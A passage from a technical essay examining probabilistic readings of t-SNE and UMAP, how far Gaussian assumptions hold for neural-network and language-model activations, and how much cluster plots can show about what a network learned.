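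At best, L estimates which pairs of inputs depend on each other directly. It is not an estimate of the precision matrix in the ordinary sense, because the precision matrix can change while L stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by 10 shrinks their true precision matrix by a factor of 100 but doesn't change L. In the three-input example, adding noise that raises every variance by 9 reduces the ratio of the precision matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest from 47 to 1.4 but, as with impostor datasets, leaves L unchanged.

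### Regenerating the graph from the model

If M described the activations, activations drawn from M should produce a neighbour graph like the one we started with. Ravuri and Lawrence touch on this in a footnote, where they state that, with Gaussian activations, a linear kernel alone can't produce the edge probabilities of their random graph, ε̃/(1 + distance²), but a nonlinear kernel such as the Cauchy kernel can. They suggest checking this through the probability that a distance takes an extreme value.

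We can do so for a layer with 768 independent units. As a simplification, let two inputs become neighbours when their squared difference falls below a fixed threshold, and choose the threshold so that two inputs plotted in the same spot have a 0.40% chance of an edge, as in the random graph. The other chances then follow from M:

| Distance in the plot | Random graph | Activations drawn from M | The same without the linear kernel |
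|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.29% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0.32% |

The full model does surprisingly well up to a distance of 3 but fails at 10, because the linear kernel makes such distant pairs much too different. Each pair at that distance has a 0.004% chance of an edge, so an input with 25,000 others that far away has one such edge on average. The random graph therefore normally contains long edges, which are impossible under M. This is the same error as in the table of slopes.

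Without the linear kernel, the graph would be close to random, because distant pairs would be neighbours almost as often as coinciding ones. The Cauchy kernel would need about 18 times its weight in M to bring the last figure down to 0.004%. The footnote is therefore right about what a Cauchy kernel can do in general, but at the weight the derivation gives the Cauchy kernel, the linear kernel accounts for nearly all of the difference between distant and coinciding pairs. The linear kernel is in M because of the replacement for log w.

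### Swapping the graph for the covariance

A model can work even if its derivation has rough steps, so the experiments matter. Ravuri and Lawrence used MNIST and two sets of gene-expression measurements. They resampled each dataset to contain exactly ten groups and at most 25,000 points, because each optimisation step inverts a matrix with one row per point. For each dataset they plotted one layout from the contrastive objective and one from the Wishart model after 50 passes of gradient-based optimisation. They describe the two layouts as "qualitatively quite similar" but report no similarity score, so this is a judgement by eye on data that were certain to contain ten groups.

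In a more informative experiment, reported in the appendix, Ravuri and Lawrence fitted a GPLVM to MNIST with a kernel much like the one in M, a sum of linear, constant, Student-t and noise terms. The GPLVM models the ordinary covariance YYᵀ, whereas the Wishart model fits the Laplacian L. They ran the GPLVM from PCA positions, once at full size and once shrunk towards zero. Each run tuned the kernel's settings for 10 passes and then moved the points for another 40. Neither run produced a plot that looked like UMAP's. Ravuri and Lawrence suggest that the Laplacian "presumably" captures different statistics of the data from the covariance.

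This comparison isn't perfectly clean. The GPLVM learned the weights of its kernel terms, while UMAP's settings fix them in the Wishart model, so more changed than the matrix. Forty passes from a PCA start may also leave a GPLVM close to where it began. But other results point the same way. Van Assel, Chiquet and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Graph Coupling View of Dimension Reduction*, ran Laplacian eigenmaps on 10,000 MNIST images and found that it identifies the digit clusters well. With that result, we can fill in all four combinations of matrix and kernel:

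| | Linear kernel | Linear kernel, Cauchy kernel and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance YYᵀ | PCA: unlike UMAP | GPLVM: unlike UMAP |
| Graph Laplacian L | Laplacian eigenmaps: digits form clusters | Wishart model: similar to UMAP |

Going from the top row to the bottom makes the clusters appear. Going from left to right within the top row does not.

Draganov and Dohn found the same thing in a different way. They started with PCA, which matches the inner products of the plotted points to those of the data, and replaced the inner products with a Gaussian kernel on the data and a Cauchy kernel on the plot. When they optimised this over all pairs of points, the layout spread out to fill the space and didn't resemble UMAP's. When they kept the kernels but used UMAP's procedure, which attracts only nearest neighbours and samples the repulsions, they got plots much like UMAP's.

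The Cauchy kernel makes islands only in combination with the neighbour graph. This complicates the choice between "structure in the data" and "structure from the kernel", because the graph is neither. The method builds it from real relations between activations but discards how large the distances were. An island in the plot requires both that inputs of one group are each other's neighbours and that the method uses only neighbour relations.

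### Many covariances for one plot

Other researchers have derived different models from the same objectives. In their earlier paper, Ravuri and colleagues give a variational reading based on a random-graph model, in which minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the activations. They call the data model, the rule that links the activations to the graph, a "free" addition because it has no effect on the layout.

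How free it is becomes clear from the options they list. One uses (L + βI)⁻¹ as the covariance, another uses the matrix exponential of −tL, which describes heat spreading along the edges. A third gives every edge a direction and makes each input's activation the average of its predecessors' plus noise. For the chain 1–2–3, with β = t = 1 and the edges of the third model running from 1 to 3, we get:

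| Data model | Correlation of inputs 1 and 2 | Correlation of inputs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (L + βI)⁻¹ | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| heat spreading along edges | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| averages of predecessors | 0.71 | 0.58 |

All three models go with the same graph, the same loss and the same plot.

The variational and MAP readings are nearly equivalent for the graph, but they differ for the activations. When every edge probability computed from the activations is 0 or 1, as with a binary neighbour graph, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood of that graph. However, the layout determines a covariance for the activations in the later paper but not in the earlier one.

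The earlier paper also works out what a fuller inference would look like. If one takes the Gaussian model on the graph seriously, the log-odds of an edge should be

log-odds from the layout + κ − (observed squared difference per unit),

where κ is the squared difference that the rest of the graph predicts for the two inputs. (This form holds for a large number of units.) Suppose the layout gives an edge even odds and κ is 3. If the observed difference is 1, the probability of the edge rises to 0.88. If it is 5, the probability falls to 0.12. The program would then have to recompute the graph as the points moved, and a layout could overrule a chance neighbour relation in the activations. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP does this.

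### The position of separate islands

Van Assel and colleagues assume two hidden graphs, one behind the activations and one behind the plot. Given a graph, the density of a set of points is a product over the edges of a kernel applied to the difference between the two connected points. Each method corresponds to a rule for which graphs are possible. UMAP lets every edge occur independently in both graphs. t-SNE gives each point exactly one outgoing edge in the data's graph and allows any n edges in the plot's graph, where n is the number of points. The loss is the cross-entropy between the distribution over graphs inferred from the activations and the one inferred from the plot.

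The kernels here depend only on differences between positions, so shifting one connected piece of the graph as a whole leaves every factor unchanged. The density stays equally high however far the piece moves, so its total is infinite and it isn't a proper probability distribution. Van Assel and colleagues proved that it becomes one if the average position of each piece is held fixed. The model describes how points lie within a piece, but not where the pieces lie relative to one another. Van Assel and colleagues regard this as the reason t-SNE and UMAP preserve large-scale arrangement poorly.

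PCA fits into the same scheme without this defect. Replacing the hidden graphs with invertible precision matrices, and giving these a Wishart prior, makes the PCA plot the best layout. Laplacian eigenmaps is a hybrid that uses a graph for the data and a full precision matrix for the plot.

As evidence, they ran t-SNE several times on 10,000 MNIST images from random starting positions. The average position of each digit varied from run to run and didn't match a PCA plot of the ten average images. They then built a starting layout that supplies the missing information. They sampled graphs from the activations, replaced each image with the average of its connected piece, averaged over the samples and applied PCA. Starting t-SNE from this layout put the digits 0, 2, 6 and 7 at the edge of the plot, as in the PCA plot of the averages. In tests on several datasets, this layout was generally a more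 reliable starting point for large-scale structure than PCA or Laplacian eigenmaps.

The argument is exact only when the graph splits into disconnected pieces. Van Assel and colleagues consider an edge between two digits very unlikely at a perplexity of 30, but each sampled graph has 10,000 edges, so if even 1% of them joined different digits, there would be 100 such edges. The digits 4, 7 and 9 came together in Böhm and colleagues' plots, which suggests that these edges exist. The varying positions may also have a simpler cause, since neighbours that start far apart attract each other so weakly that they may never meet. The experiment can't distinguish this from the defect in the model.

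Still, their reading conflicts sharply with the implied covariance M. If two inputs are on opposite sides of the plot, each 10 units from its centre, and in different islands with no edges between them, their activations have a correlation of −0.44 under M and exactly 0 under the covariance (L + βI)⁻¹ from the earlier paper. According to Van Assel and colleagues, the relative position of the islands contains no information about the activations. On this point, their reading is closest to what the programs compute. Without edges, only repulsion acts between the islands, and it would push them apart in the same way whatever their activations were.

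### What the Cauchy kernel stands for

In M, the Cauchy kernel is part of a covariance. Keck, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, instead interpret it as a probability. They draw a random threshold and join all pairs of points that are closer than the threshold, so the weight of an edge is the probability that it appears. If the threshold has an exponential distribution, this probability is exp(−distance), which is UMAP's formula for the data once distances are rescaled around each point. Drawing a separate threshold for every data point, and keeping an edge if it appears for either of its ends, gives UMAP's rule for combining the two directed weights of each edge. On the plot, the similarity 1/(1 + aδ²ᵇ) is the probability that a threshold from a log-logistic distribution exceeds the distance δ.

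Keck and colleagues show that any probability distribution over positive thresholds yields a valid variant of UMAP, so this account doesn't single out these two distributions. They ran UMAP on 10,000 MNIST images, drawing the thresholds on the plot from a Weibull distribution and leaving everything else at its defaults. As they made the distribution's tails heavier, the clusters moved further apart, much as in the experiments with the output kernel described earlier. The theory allows all of these plots equally, so readers can't use it to decide which gaps to believe.

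The random threshold is also hard to reconcile with UMAP's cross-entropy loss, which treats edges as independent. Suppose a point has neighbours at rescaled distances of 1 and 2, so that the edges have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.14. With a single threshold, the longer edge can appear only if the shorter one does, so the probability of both is 0.14. If the edges are independent, the probability of both is 0.05, and the longer edge has a 0.09 probability of appearing alone, which is impossible with a single threshold. Keck and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP discards all dependence between edges.

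Some mathematicians doubt that the weights are probabilities. In the thesis *The Theory behind UMAP?*, Wegmann (2026) repairs several errors in the category theory behind the method and confirms that the weights around a single data point follow from the repaired theory. But the original UMAP paper doesn't define an event whose probability an edge weight could be, and Wegmann is "not yet convinced" by the interpretation. Wegmann also notes that no theorem connects the theory to the layout that the program produces. Random thresholds supply an event, which answers part of this objection, but they don't explain why the threshold should follow an exponential distribution for the data and a log-logistic one for the plot, or why the loss should ignore the dependence that the thresholds create.

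Draganov and Dohn did without probability altogether. They modified locally linear embedding, which rebuilds each data point as a weighted sum of its neighbours. For example, a point at 1 with neighbours at 0 and 4 gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The method then looks for positions that the same weights rebuild as well as possible. In their version, the Cauchy kernel defines the inner product used in the rebuilding. The resulting gradient attracts two points according to their weights in each other's reconstruction, and repels them by a constant plus a term that counts two-step paths between them in the neighbour graph.

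Draganov and Dohn's plots from this objective matched UMAP's and gave similar accuracy when they classified points by their neighbours. UMAP even lowered the objective faster than direct gradient descent did. They conjecture that UMAP nearly always comes within a constant factor of the objective's best possible value, but they failed to reproduce t-SNE in this way. If the conjecture is right, two points that are close in a UMAP plot must have neighbourhoods that overlap heavily in the data. The conjecture doesn't imply anything about the covariance of their activations.

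De Bodt and colleagues go further and treat both methods simply as ways to draw a graph. They point out that t-SNE and UMAP can run on graphs that don't come from measurements, such as networks of citations between papers. A citation network has no units or activations, so it has no covariance between data points across units.

### Consequences of a kernel that isn't unique

| Reading | Meaning of the Cauchy kernel | Two islands with no edges between them |
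|---|---|---|
| Ravuri and Lawrence | part of the covariance between inputs | very different activations, possibly with negative correlation |
| Ravuri and colleagues | chance of an edge | depends on the data model one adds |
| Van Assel and colleagues | factor in a density, one per edge | relative position is arbitrary |
| Keck and colleagues | chance that a random threshold exceeds the distance | edges are unlikely |
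| Draganov and Dohn | inner product for rebuilding points from neighbours | no shared neighbours |

In all of these readings, the activations affect the layout through relations between neighbours, and the analyst chooses the plot's kernel without consulting the data. The readings differ on what that kernel implies about the activations. No plot can settle this, because they all describe the same or nearly the same objective.

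Anyone can change the output kernel in the code and see the islands split or merge, so its effect on the plot is an experimental fact under any interpretation of the objective. The covariance kernel is part of a model that someone fitted to the objective afterwards. A good-looking plot doesn't confirm the covariance kernel, because the same plot is equally compatible with a covariance of another form or with none.

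Some claims about activations therefore depend more than others on which reading we choose. The claim that certain inputs are mostly each other's neighbours holds under every reading, but the claim that two islands have negatively correlated activations holds under only one, where it relies on an approximation that is off by a factor of ten at the distances in question. A researcher who wants the covariance between inputs can compute YYᵀ/d from the activations with a single matrix multiplication.

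## Where the Gaussian model fails for neural activations

The covariance that Ravuri and Lawrence derive from a plot describes the activations only if the activations follow the Gaussian model behind it. Islands in the plot don't rule out this model, because its Gaussian assumption applies to units, whereas the islands are groups of inputs. They would be unexpected if the inputs themselves were drawn from a single Gaussian, which has only one dense centre.

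### What has to be Gaussian

In the model, each column of Y, which holds one unit's activations on all n inputs, is an independent draw from the same Gaussian. The rows of Y are the data points, and they can form a cloud of almost any shape.

The Gaussian model can produce clusters. Suppose every activation has variance 1, two inputs in the same group have a covariance of 0.9, and two inputs in different groups have a covariance of 0. One unit's activations might then be near 0.7 for all of group A and near −1.2 for all of group B, while the next unit would have new random values for both groups. The expected squared difference per unit is 0.2 within a group and 2 between groups, so after a few hundred units the inputs' activation vectors form two tight clusters with a wide gap. A histogram of one unit's activations over all the inputs would have two peaks, which is also consistent with the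 model.

To test the model, we have to look across the units. If the model holds, a histogram of one input's d activations should show a bell curve, and plotting two inputs' activations against each other, with a dot for each unit, should show an elliptical cloud. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, gives a quick check because it is 3 for any Gaussian. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes it across all the units of a language model for one token (a word or piece of a word).

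### Random weights produce the model

A layer with random weights follows the model almost by construction. Before any nonlinearity, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. If the weights are independent Gaussians and the inputs are fixed, the unit's activations on the n inputs are linear combinations of the same Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance for two inputs is proportional to the dot product of the two activation vectors in the layer below. Every other unit in the layer has its own weights but receives the same vectors, so its activations are another independent draw with the same covariance.

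In a narrow network, the activation vectors from the layer below are also random, and the units in a layer are dependent because they all receive the same vectors. As the layers widen, the dot products between these vectors converge to fixed averages, and the units become independent. The central limit theorem gives the same result for non-Gaussian weights. Researchers call this limit the neural network Gaussian process.

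The limit supports only part of the MAP reading. The covariance it produces depends on the inputs and the architecture, and need not match a Cauchy kernel on two plotted coordinates. The limit also holds for untrained weights, so the assumption that units are interchangeable and independent fits best before training. Training adjusts the weights of all the units together, so there is no reason to expect the assumption to hold afterward.

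### How far a single distance can stray

The spread of the squared distance between two inputs depends on these assumptions. Let k̃ be the expected squared difference per unit. For d equal, independent, Gaussian units, Ravuri and Lawrence prove that the squared distance has mean d·k̃ and variance 2d·k̃², so its relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is √(2/d). With 4,096 units, the relative spread is 2.2%, so a single measured distance determines k̃ to within a few percent.

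For independent units that are unequal or non-Gaussian, let vₖ be the variance of the difference in unit k, and let κₖ be its excess kurtosis, meaning the kurtosis minus 3. The relative spread becomes

√( Σ (2 + κₖ) vₖ² ) / Σ vₖ.

The table applies this formula to two unrelated inputs. The difference between two independent activations has half the excess kurtosis of the activations themselves.

| 4,096 independent units | Relative spread of the squared distance |
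|---|---|
| equal and Gaussian | 2.2% |
| equal and Gaussian, with negative values set to zero | 2.8% |
| equal, with a kurtosis of 30 | 6.2% |
| equal, each switched on for 1% of inputs | 11% |
| Gaussian, one unit with 10% of the variance | 14% |
| Gaussian, one unit with half the variance | 71% |

Heavy tails cause limited error in the Gaussian model when thousands of equal units share them, because the errors average out. Unequal units cause much more error. In the last row, one of the 4,096 units accounts for 99.98% of the variance of the squared distance.

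The dominant unit also largely determines which inputs are neighbours. Among 10,000 unrelated inputs, one with an average value in this unit has nearly all of its 15 nearest neighbours within 0.2 standard deviations of it in that unit, a band that holds only 16% of the inputs. The other units determine which inputs inside the band are nearest. The neighbour graph can therefore still preserve clusters in the other units, even if those clusters contribute very little to the distances. For example, if there are ten groups of 1,000 inputs, and the other units make squared distances 10% larger between groups than within them, an input's 15 nearest neighbours still come from its own group.

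Correlated units have the same effect as unequal ones. If 4,096 units consist of ten independent patterns with about 410 copies of each, the relative spread is √(2/10), or 45%. In general, we replace the variances vₖ with the eigenvalues λ of the d × d covariance between units. For Gaussian units the spread is then √(2/PR), where

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

is the participation ratio, an effective number of independent units. It is 10 for the copied patterns and about 4 when one unit has half the variance.

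Rotating the coordinates turns the problem of dominant units into the problem of correlated units, because it spreads a dominant unit's variance over all the units. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a language model's activations and builds the rotation into the model's weights, which removes the extreme units without changing the model's output. The distances between inputs stay exactly the same, so the t-SNE and UMAP plots do too.

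### Unequal units in trained language models

Trained language models differ in how evenly the variance of their activations is spread across dimensions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this evenness with the participation ratio in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The ratio dipped in the middle layers of all eight. Qwen-3B had a much lower ratio than Mistral-7B, although the two scored about equally well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A model's performance therefore doesn't show how well its activations fit the Gaussian formula for distances.

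Models trained to produce sentence embeddings are often closer to the ideal. Parupudi (2026) compared 19 encoders in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. In ten of them, no dimension held more than 1% of the variance, and most of these had been trained on pairs of similar sentences with a loss based on cosine similarity. The other nine, mostly plain language models, had at least one dimension above 1%. The type of training didn't fully determine the result, since multilingual BERT, a plain language model, has evenly spread variance and E5-Mistral, a sentence encoder, does not.

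### Massive activations

The most extreme departures from the Gaussian model come from single values called massive activations, usually defined as larger than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same activation vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found them in 20 of 24 recent open models. The largest was 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B, in a vector whose median was 31.2. If that vector had 5,000 other values of median size, the largest would still account for more than 99.99% of its squared length. Three of the four models without massive activations were Qwen3.5 models, which have much smaller activations overall.

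Massive activations typically number fewer than ten, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They occupy fixed units, and their size hardly depends on the text. They usually appear at the first token, a full stop or a line break, so their effect on a plot depends on which rows the researcher puts into Y.

If every row comes from the same position, a massive activation has nearly the same value in every row and cancels when we subtract one row from another. Liu and Wu took all their BERT vectors from the same special position, so a constant value would not affect their Euclidean distances. If the rows come from all positions in a text, the first tokens become extreme outliers. Leaving those tokens out removes the outliers, but the units remain unequal. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026)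 distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which are units with unusually large values across many tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how strongly one such row dominates. If c is the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others, a single direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. In a text of 2,000 tokens, a first vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others gives c ≈ 500, so one direction holds at least 99.8%. The researchers also measured the entropy of the singular values, which is low when few directions dominate. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, it fell to 0.02 bits in the affected layers. When they removed one block's contribution to the first token, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits,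 so the massive activations cause the concentration.

Training creates these values. In two Pythia models they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The three leading units were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. One would expect this variation if units start out interchangeable, so that any of them could develop the largest values. By the end of training, a few units were far larger than the rest. With units sorted by size, the largest ratio between consecutive units grew from nearly 1 to about 17.

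Longer training can make the peaks larger. In the Ling-mini model, Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens of training and 10,240 after 20 trillion. Changes to the architecture do not always prevent massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models that formed the same kind of outlier inside a separate, protected channel for their answer.

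Massive activations also violate the Gaussian model's assumption that units vary independently. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single unit in the input to one feed-forward block. When that unit's value passes a threshold, the block produces massive values in several output units at once.

### Heavy tails

Kurtosis differs greatly between architectures. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports values below 10 for each unit in models with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation than standard attention. In Qwen2.5, which uses standard attention, some units in the attention layers exceeded 30. If 4,096 units had equal variance and a kurtosis of 30, the relative spread would be 6.2%, but if one unit with that kurtosis held half the total variance, the spread would be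 almost 200%.

Good performance does not require heavy-tailed activations. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) compares two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them redesigned, whose losses fell at the same rate during training. Some activations in the redesigned model had kurtosis orders of magnitude lower than in the other. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) traces the growth of kurtosis to the training updates and finds that a lower learning rate or a different optimiser reduces it. The Gaussian model could therefore fit one network's activations much better than another's, even if the two networks perform equally well.

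### Sparse features

Many interpretability researchers think of an activation vector as a sum of features, each with its own direction and a strength that is zero for most inputs. The Gaussian model can still hold even though these sparse strengths are far from Gaussian. Let sᵢ be the list of feature strengths for input i, and suppose the directions are independent Gaussian vectors. A unit's activation for input i is then a weighted sum of the strengths in sᵢ, with the unit's own random weights, as in the untrained layer. The unit's activations for the n inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian. The covariance between its activations for two inputs is proportional to the dot product of their lists of strengths, so inputs that share active features get similar activations.

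*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes the related idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If those directions look random, sparse features are compatible with the Gaussian model.

The Gaussian model fails when each feature has its own unit. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate features this way, and their outputs are mostly zeros. If each of 4,096 independent features takes the value 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, two inputs differ in 81 features on average, with a standard deviation of 9. The Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of less than 2.

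*Neighbor Embedding for High-Dimensional Sparse Poisson Data* (Mudrik and Charles, 2026) introduces p-SNE, a variant of t-SNE for a related kind of data, tables of small counts. The Euclidean distance between 1 and 2 is the same as between 20 and 21. p-SNE instead treats each count as the mean of a Poisson distribution and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, which is 0.31 for 1 and 2 but only 0.02 for 20 and 21. p-SNE keeps the Cauchy kernel in the low-dimensional plot but replaces t-SNE's loss with a bounded one, the Hellinger distance.

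Mudrik and Charles counted 100 common words in 350 paper abstracts from five research areas, and 82% of the counts were zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified each abstract's research area from the p-SNE layout with 84% accuracy, the best result among ten methods. p-SNE also came first on spike counts from 200 mouse neurons over 630 trials (83% zeros), where classifiers predicted how fast the pattern in front of the mouse was moving. On simulated counts along a curve, it came second to an eigenvector method.

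These results support the claim that Euclidean neighbours can be poor neighbours in sparse data. They don't directly apply to sparse autoencoders, whose outputs are continuous strengths rather than counts. None of the five datasets came from an artificial network.

### Extreme inputs and central inputs

t-SNE and UMAP still produce orderly plots when the Gaussian model fails badly. The heavy-tailed noise that Draganov and Dohn added to a flat sheet, and that barely changed the UMAP plot, came from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. This distribution has infinite variance, so the covariance that the MAP reading is supposed to recover did not even exist in that direction.

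t-SNE has a hard limit on how remote it can make a point look. To measure remoteness, Bergam and colleagues take the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the others and divide its width by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). Their Theorem 9 shows that in a large dataset no settled t-SNE layout can exceed a ratio of about 3.27, however extreme the input is. The reason is the minimum total affinity that t-SNE's symmetric step gives every point. Even the most remote point keeps at least 1/(2n), while its total similarity q on the page shrinks as it moves away. Beyond some distance, attraction wins.

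In practice the ratio rarely passed 0.2. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them together. A first token whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the other tokens' vectors would also look ordinary in a t-SNE plot.

A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE plot far more than a remote one. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single "poison point" at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, all the points are nearly the same distance apart, but the squared distance from any point to the mean is only about half the squared distance between two points. The poison point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. At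 a perplexity of 30, with the other 399 points equally far away, t-SNE would assign it about 55% of each point's affinity.

A single poison point affected UMAP less, probably because it takes only one place in each list of neighbours and the exact weights hardly matter. Several poison points still changed the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably.

Bergam and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,225 BBC news articles in five topics, using 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. They made each poison point by averaging one of two cluster centres with ten random articles, so that the point connected articles on different topics. Adding 220 poison points halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot, but adding 1,100 outliers far from the data didn't lower it.

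The poison points were artificial, but some real texts hold a similar place in the neighbour graph of a language model's activations. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measured Euclidean distances between the final activation vectors of different texts. For Pythia on a collection of books, all the distances were above 15 and only two were below 20. The neighbour counts were also highly skewed, with a few texts appearing in the neighbour lists of many others. Such hubs could blur islands in the same way as the poison points.

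### Outliers in UMAP plots of LLaMA

Ning and colleagues found a different kind of outlier in UMAP plots of LLaMa-7B activations. To guard against massive activations, they had left out the first token and used cosine distance, which ignores vector length. Even so, in three of six runs a few remote points squeezed the rest of the plot into a smaller area.

They examined 15 of their 64 text passages and found such points in two. One passage had a single outlier among its 90,068 vectors, at the full stop after the recipe title "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, all from one layer's attention output, and 134 of them belonged to the vertical bar character. The vertical-bar vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one another. The full stop had a similarity of only 0.08 to one of the bars, yet UMAP drew the two in practically the same place, even though it was using cosine distance.

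The outliers became more frequent when Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to more data. Many plots of 100,000 vectors had none, but nearly all plots of 500,000 had some. They had no good explanation for this, but the cause may be the size of the odd group relative to the number of neighbours. A sample of 100,000 from their 5.8 million vectors would include two or three of the 137, so most of their neighbours would have to be ordinary vectors, which pull them in. A sample of 500,000 would include about 12, plus similar vectors from other passages. If there are enough of these to fill one another's neighbour lists, nothing links the group to the rest of the plot, and repulsion pushes it away.

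The outliers did not affect the main finding. In every run, the outputs of attention layers and of feed-forward layers occupied separate regions.

### What still works and what can be repaired

Building a neighbour graph does not require Gaussian data, so t-SNE and UMAP can be useful on heavy-tailed, unequal or correlated units if the neighbours are meaningful.

The covariance interpretation lacks this protection. In the three-input example from the first section, the log-likelihoods of two layouts differed by 3 with four units. If the units are independent, this difference grows in proportion to their number. If 4,096 units vary like only 4 independent ones, a GPLVM that treats all 4,096 as independent overstates the log odds about a thousandfold. The Wishart model for L avoids this mistake because d does not appear in it, but the step from L back to the activations still assumes equal,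 independent, Gaussian units.

To improve the choice of nearest neighbours, researchers commonly use cosine distance or standardise the data. Cosine distance compares the directions of two rows. Standardising subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every unit has the same variance.

| Problem | Cosine distance | Standardising |
|---|---|---|
| a few very long rows | removes it | reduces it |
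| one unit with much of the variance | leaves it | removes it |
| strongly correlated units | leaves it | leaves it |
| a point at the mean of the data | reduces it | leaves it |

A good argument for cosine distance in transformers is that most of them normalise each vector before passing it to the next block, so the block responds far more to the vector's direction than to its length, as McClendon and colleagues point out. Cosine distance also weakens a poison point. With 400 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the squared distance from their mean to each vector is about half the squared distance between any two vectors. Scaling all the vectors, including the mean, to length one raises that proportion to 95%.

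A unit that dominates a vector's length also dominates its direction. Parupudi compared similarity measures by how closely their rankings of sentence pairs matched human labels. For the nine encoders with concentrated variance, a measure based on the rank order of the units beat cosine by an average of 0.053 in rank correlation. Scaling all the vectors to length one barely changed this gap. Projecting out the few directions with the most variance removed most of the gap, but also discarded any information those directions carried. For the ten encoders with evenly spread variance, no alternative was noticeably better than cosine.

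Standardising directly corrects for dominant units, and Parupudi cites earlier work that used it to repair cosine similarity. It is less effective against a single extreme row. If one row out of 2,000 has a massive value in some unit, that value is still about 45 standard deviations from the mean after standardising. This adds about 2,000 to the row's squared distance from each other row, while a typical squared distance across 4,096 units is 8,192.

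Whitening also removes the correlations between units, by rescaling the data so that the units' covariance matrix becomes the identity. With few inputs, this can erase all information about which inputs are neighbours. If n inputs span n − 1 dimensions, as they usually do when there are no more inputs than units, whitening places them at the vertices of a regular simplex, where they are all the same distance apart.

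Each of these steps changes which inputs count as neighbours. With raw activations, two inputs are neighbours if they have similar values in the units or directions with the most variance, whereas with standardised activations they need similar values across most of the units, including many that may carry little besides noise.

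## How much a cluster picture says about what a network learned

A plot is evidence for a claim only if the plot is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the plot if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before seeing the plot by this ratio gives its odds afterwards.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a layer contains well-separated clusters, and the plot then shows clean islands. If layers with such clusters produce islands 95% of the time and layers without them produce islands 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the probability that the layer contains clusters rises only to 61%. If layers without clusters produce islands just 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the probability rises to 95%. Layers with clusters produce islands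 equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often islands appear without them.

Nobody has measured these rates for neural activations, so the numbers are only illustrations. In the first case, a plot without islands has a probability of 5% if the clusters exist and 40% if they don't, so seeing one lowers the probability of clusters from 50% to 11%. If a method often draws islands when the data has no clusters, a plot without islands is stronger evidence against clusters than a plot with islands is for them.

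### The claim and its rivals

The ratio depends on what would be true if the claim were false. Suppose a plot like Liu and Wu's has an island of 50 sentences that all use the "way" construction. If the alternative is that the construction has nothing to do with the activations, the island is overwhelming evidence for the claim, because 50 sentences drawn at random from the 800 would all share a construction less than once in 10²⁹ tries.

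A cluster picture does much less to rule out other explanations. An impostor dataset has far weaker clusters than the original but exactly the same t-SNE solutions, so the likelihood ratio between strong and weak clusters can be exactly 1. The ratio may also be close to 1 between "BERT represents the construction" and "BERT's summary vector reflects the word *way*", because both predict the island in the plot.

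Of the three claims from the first section, the plot therefore bears mainly on the claim that the activations are clustered, and specifically on which activations are neighbours. The other two claims are that training produced the clusters and that the network uses them. The plot can support these only by making it more likely that the clusters exist. Suppose a layer has a 50% chance of containing clusters, and networks use half of the clusters that exist. Before the plot, the probability that the layer contains clusters that the network uses is 25%. A plot that makes the clusters 95% certain raises this to 47.5%, and no plot could raise it above 50%. The same arithmetic applies to the claim about training.

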